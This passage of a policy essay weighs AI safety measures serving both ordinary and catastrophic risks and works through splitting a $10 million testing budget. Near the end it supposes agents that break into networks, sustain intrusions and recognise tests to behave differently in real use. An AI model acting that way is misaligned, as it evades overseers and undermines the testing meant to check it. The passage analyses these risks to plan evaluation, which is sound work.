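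The checkpoint argument is better used as a list of things to fund, though people often use it as a reason to relax. Australia's government learned about the Medicare breach three months late, so that checkpoint failed. If humanity's safety depends on checkpoints, someone has to pay people to watch them and give those people the authority to stop a project.

### Which measures serve both purposes

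Some measures would help whichever side is right about the future. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples include reporting of harmful incidents, early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. The table compares some of these with other ways to spend the money.

| Measure | Use against ordinary failures | Use against catastrophic scenarios |
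|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Shows which failures recur | Alerts outsiders to break-ins and near misses |
| Outside access for testers | Lets clinicians and others check real products | Lets specialists check agents, logs and monitoring |
| Staged release, starting with few users | Reveals bad answers before millions of people see them | Limits misuse, but not misconduct during internal testing |
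| Clinicians' review of crisis advice | Strong | Almost none |
| Secure environments for testing agents | Little | Strong |
| Screening of orders for genetic material | Almost none | Strong against engineered pandemics |

The measures in the top three rows serve both purposes only if someone designs them to. An incident form that covers only injuries would miss an agent that got into a government portal without hurting anyone. Outside testers who see only the finished chatbot can't check whether the company monitors its internal agents. Staged release needs a rule for stopping, or the company may treat the first stage as a formality.

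Some measures help with one danger and worsen another. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, outsiders can study the model, but nobody can recall it if it proves dangerous. If only a few licensed companies could build powerful models, governments could watch them more easily, but a single flaw could affect every product built on those models. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour openness, while staying ready to change course. That seems reasonable for models whose abilities testers understand well, but much less so for a model like Mythos 5, whose limits METR couldn't find.

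Testing for ordinary failures and testing for catastrophic risks mostly require different specialists. A child psychiatrist can't easily test whether an agent can escape a network, and a network specialist shouldn't judge advice about eating disorders. But the two do compete for general engineers, computing time and, above all, money. A company may also tolerate only so many outside teams, because each one needs employees to answer its questions.

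### Dividing a $10 million testing budget

Suppose a public testing institute has $10 million for the coming year. It spends the first $2 million on things that help with both ordinary failures and catastrophic risks: an incident-reporting system, access to company logs, and people who read samples of transcripts to check the automated evaluators. It then has $8 million left to divide between the two.

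The institute estimates that its first $1 million of testing for ordinary failures would save 40 lives. Each further million would save fewer lives (30, 22, 16, 12, 9, 7 and then 5) because the testers would look for the most dangerous failures first. The full $8 million would save 141 lives.

For catastrophic scenarios, the institute guesses that the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 and that the first $1 million of tests would remove 1/20,000 of it. That would lower the yearly chance by 1 in 200 million, saving 40 expected lives. It assumes that the benefit of each further million falls at the same rate as before. The institute doesn't trust this guess, so it also tries a low one of 1 in 4 billion (2 lives) and a high one of 1 in 2 million (4,000 lives).

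| Division of the $8 million | Expected lives saved, low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on ordinary failures | 141 | 141 | 141 |
| $4 million on each | 113 | 216 | 10,908 |
| All on catastrophic scenarios | 7 | 141 | 14,100 |

Averaging the three columns would favour spending everything on catastrophic scenarios, but almost entirely because of the high guess, which may be the least reliable number in the table. The even split is more robust because it achieves at least 77% of the best possible result in every column, while spending everything on one side could achieve as little as 1% or 5%. Splitting the money works because the first few million dollars do the most good on each side. It would be much less attractive if the eighth million were as useful as the first.

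The institute spends $4 million on ordinary failures and $4 million on catastrophic risks. The money for ordinary failures pays for long conversations in several languages, clinicians to judge the answers, and repeat tests after each major update. The money for catastrophic risks pays for a secure environment for testing agents and a trial of whether AI helps beginners do a harmless laboratory task, compared with a control group that has only a search engine.

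The institute should also write down what would change the division:

- If companies start paying independent testers to check crisis advice, the institute's first million there would save fewer than 40 lives, and some of the money should move.
- If incident reports show that a common failure is killing many more people than expected, and testing could prevent it, money should move towards ordinary failures.
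- If a large, well-designed trial finds that AI gives beginners little help, the institute should cut that work until a more capable model appears.
- If an agent can keep up an intrusion for weeks while defenders try to stop it, the guess of 1 in 10,000 should rise.
- If agents recognise nearly every test and behave differently in real use, the tests are worth less. The institute should then put the money into monitoring real use, even though the danger itself may have grown.

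The institute could easily get the last case wrong, because bad news about a danger feels like a reason to spend more on its existing work. A review after six months would let it move the money before it renews contracts. Until then, it could hold back $1 million, $500,000 from each side, which by its own estimates would delay the least useful work.
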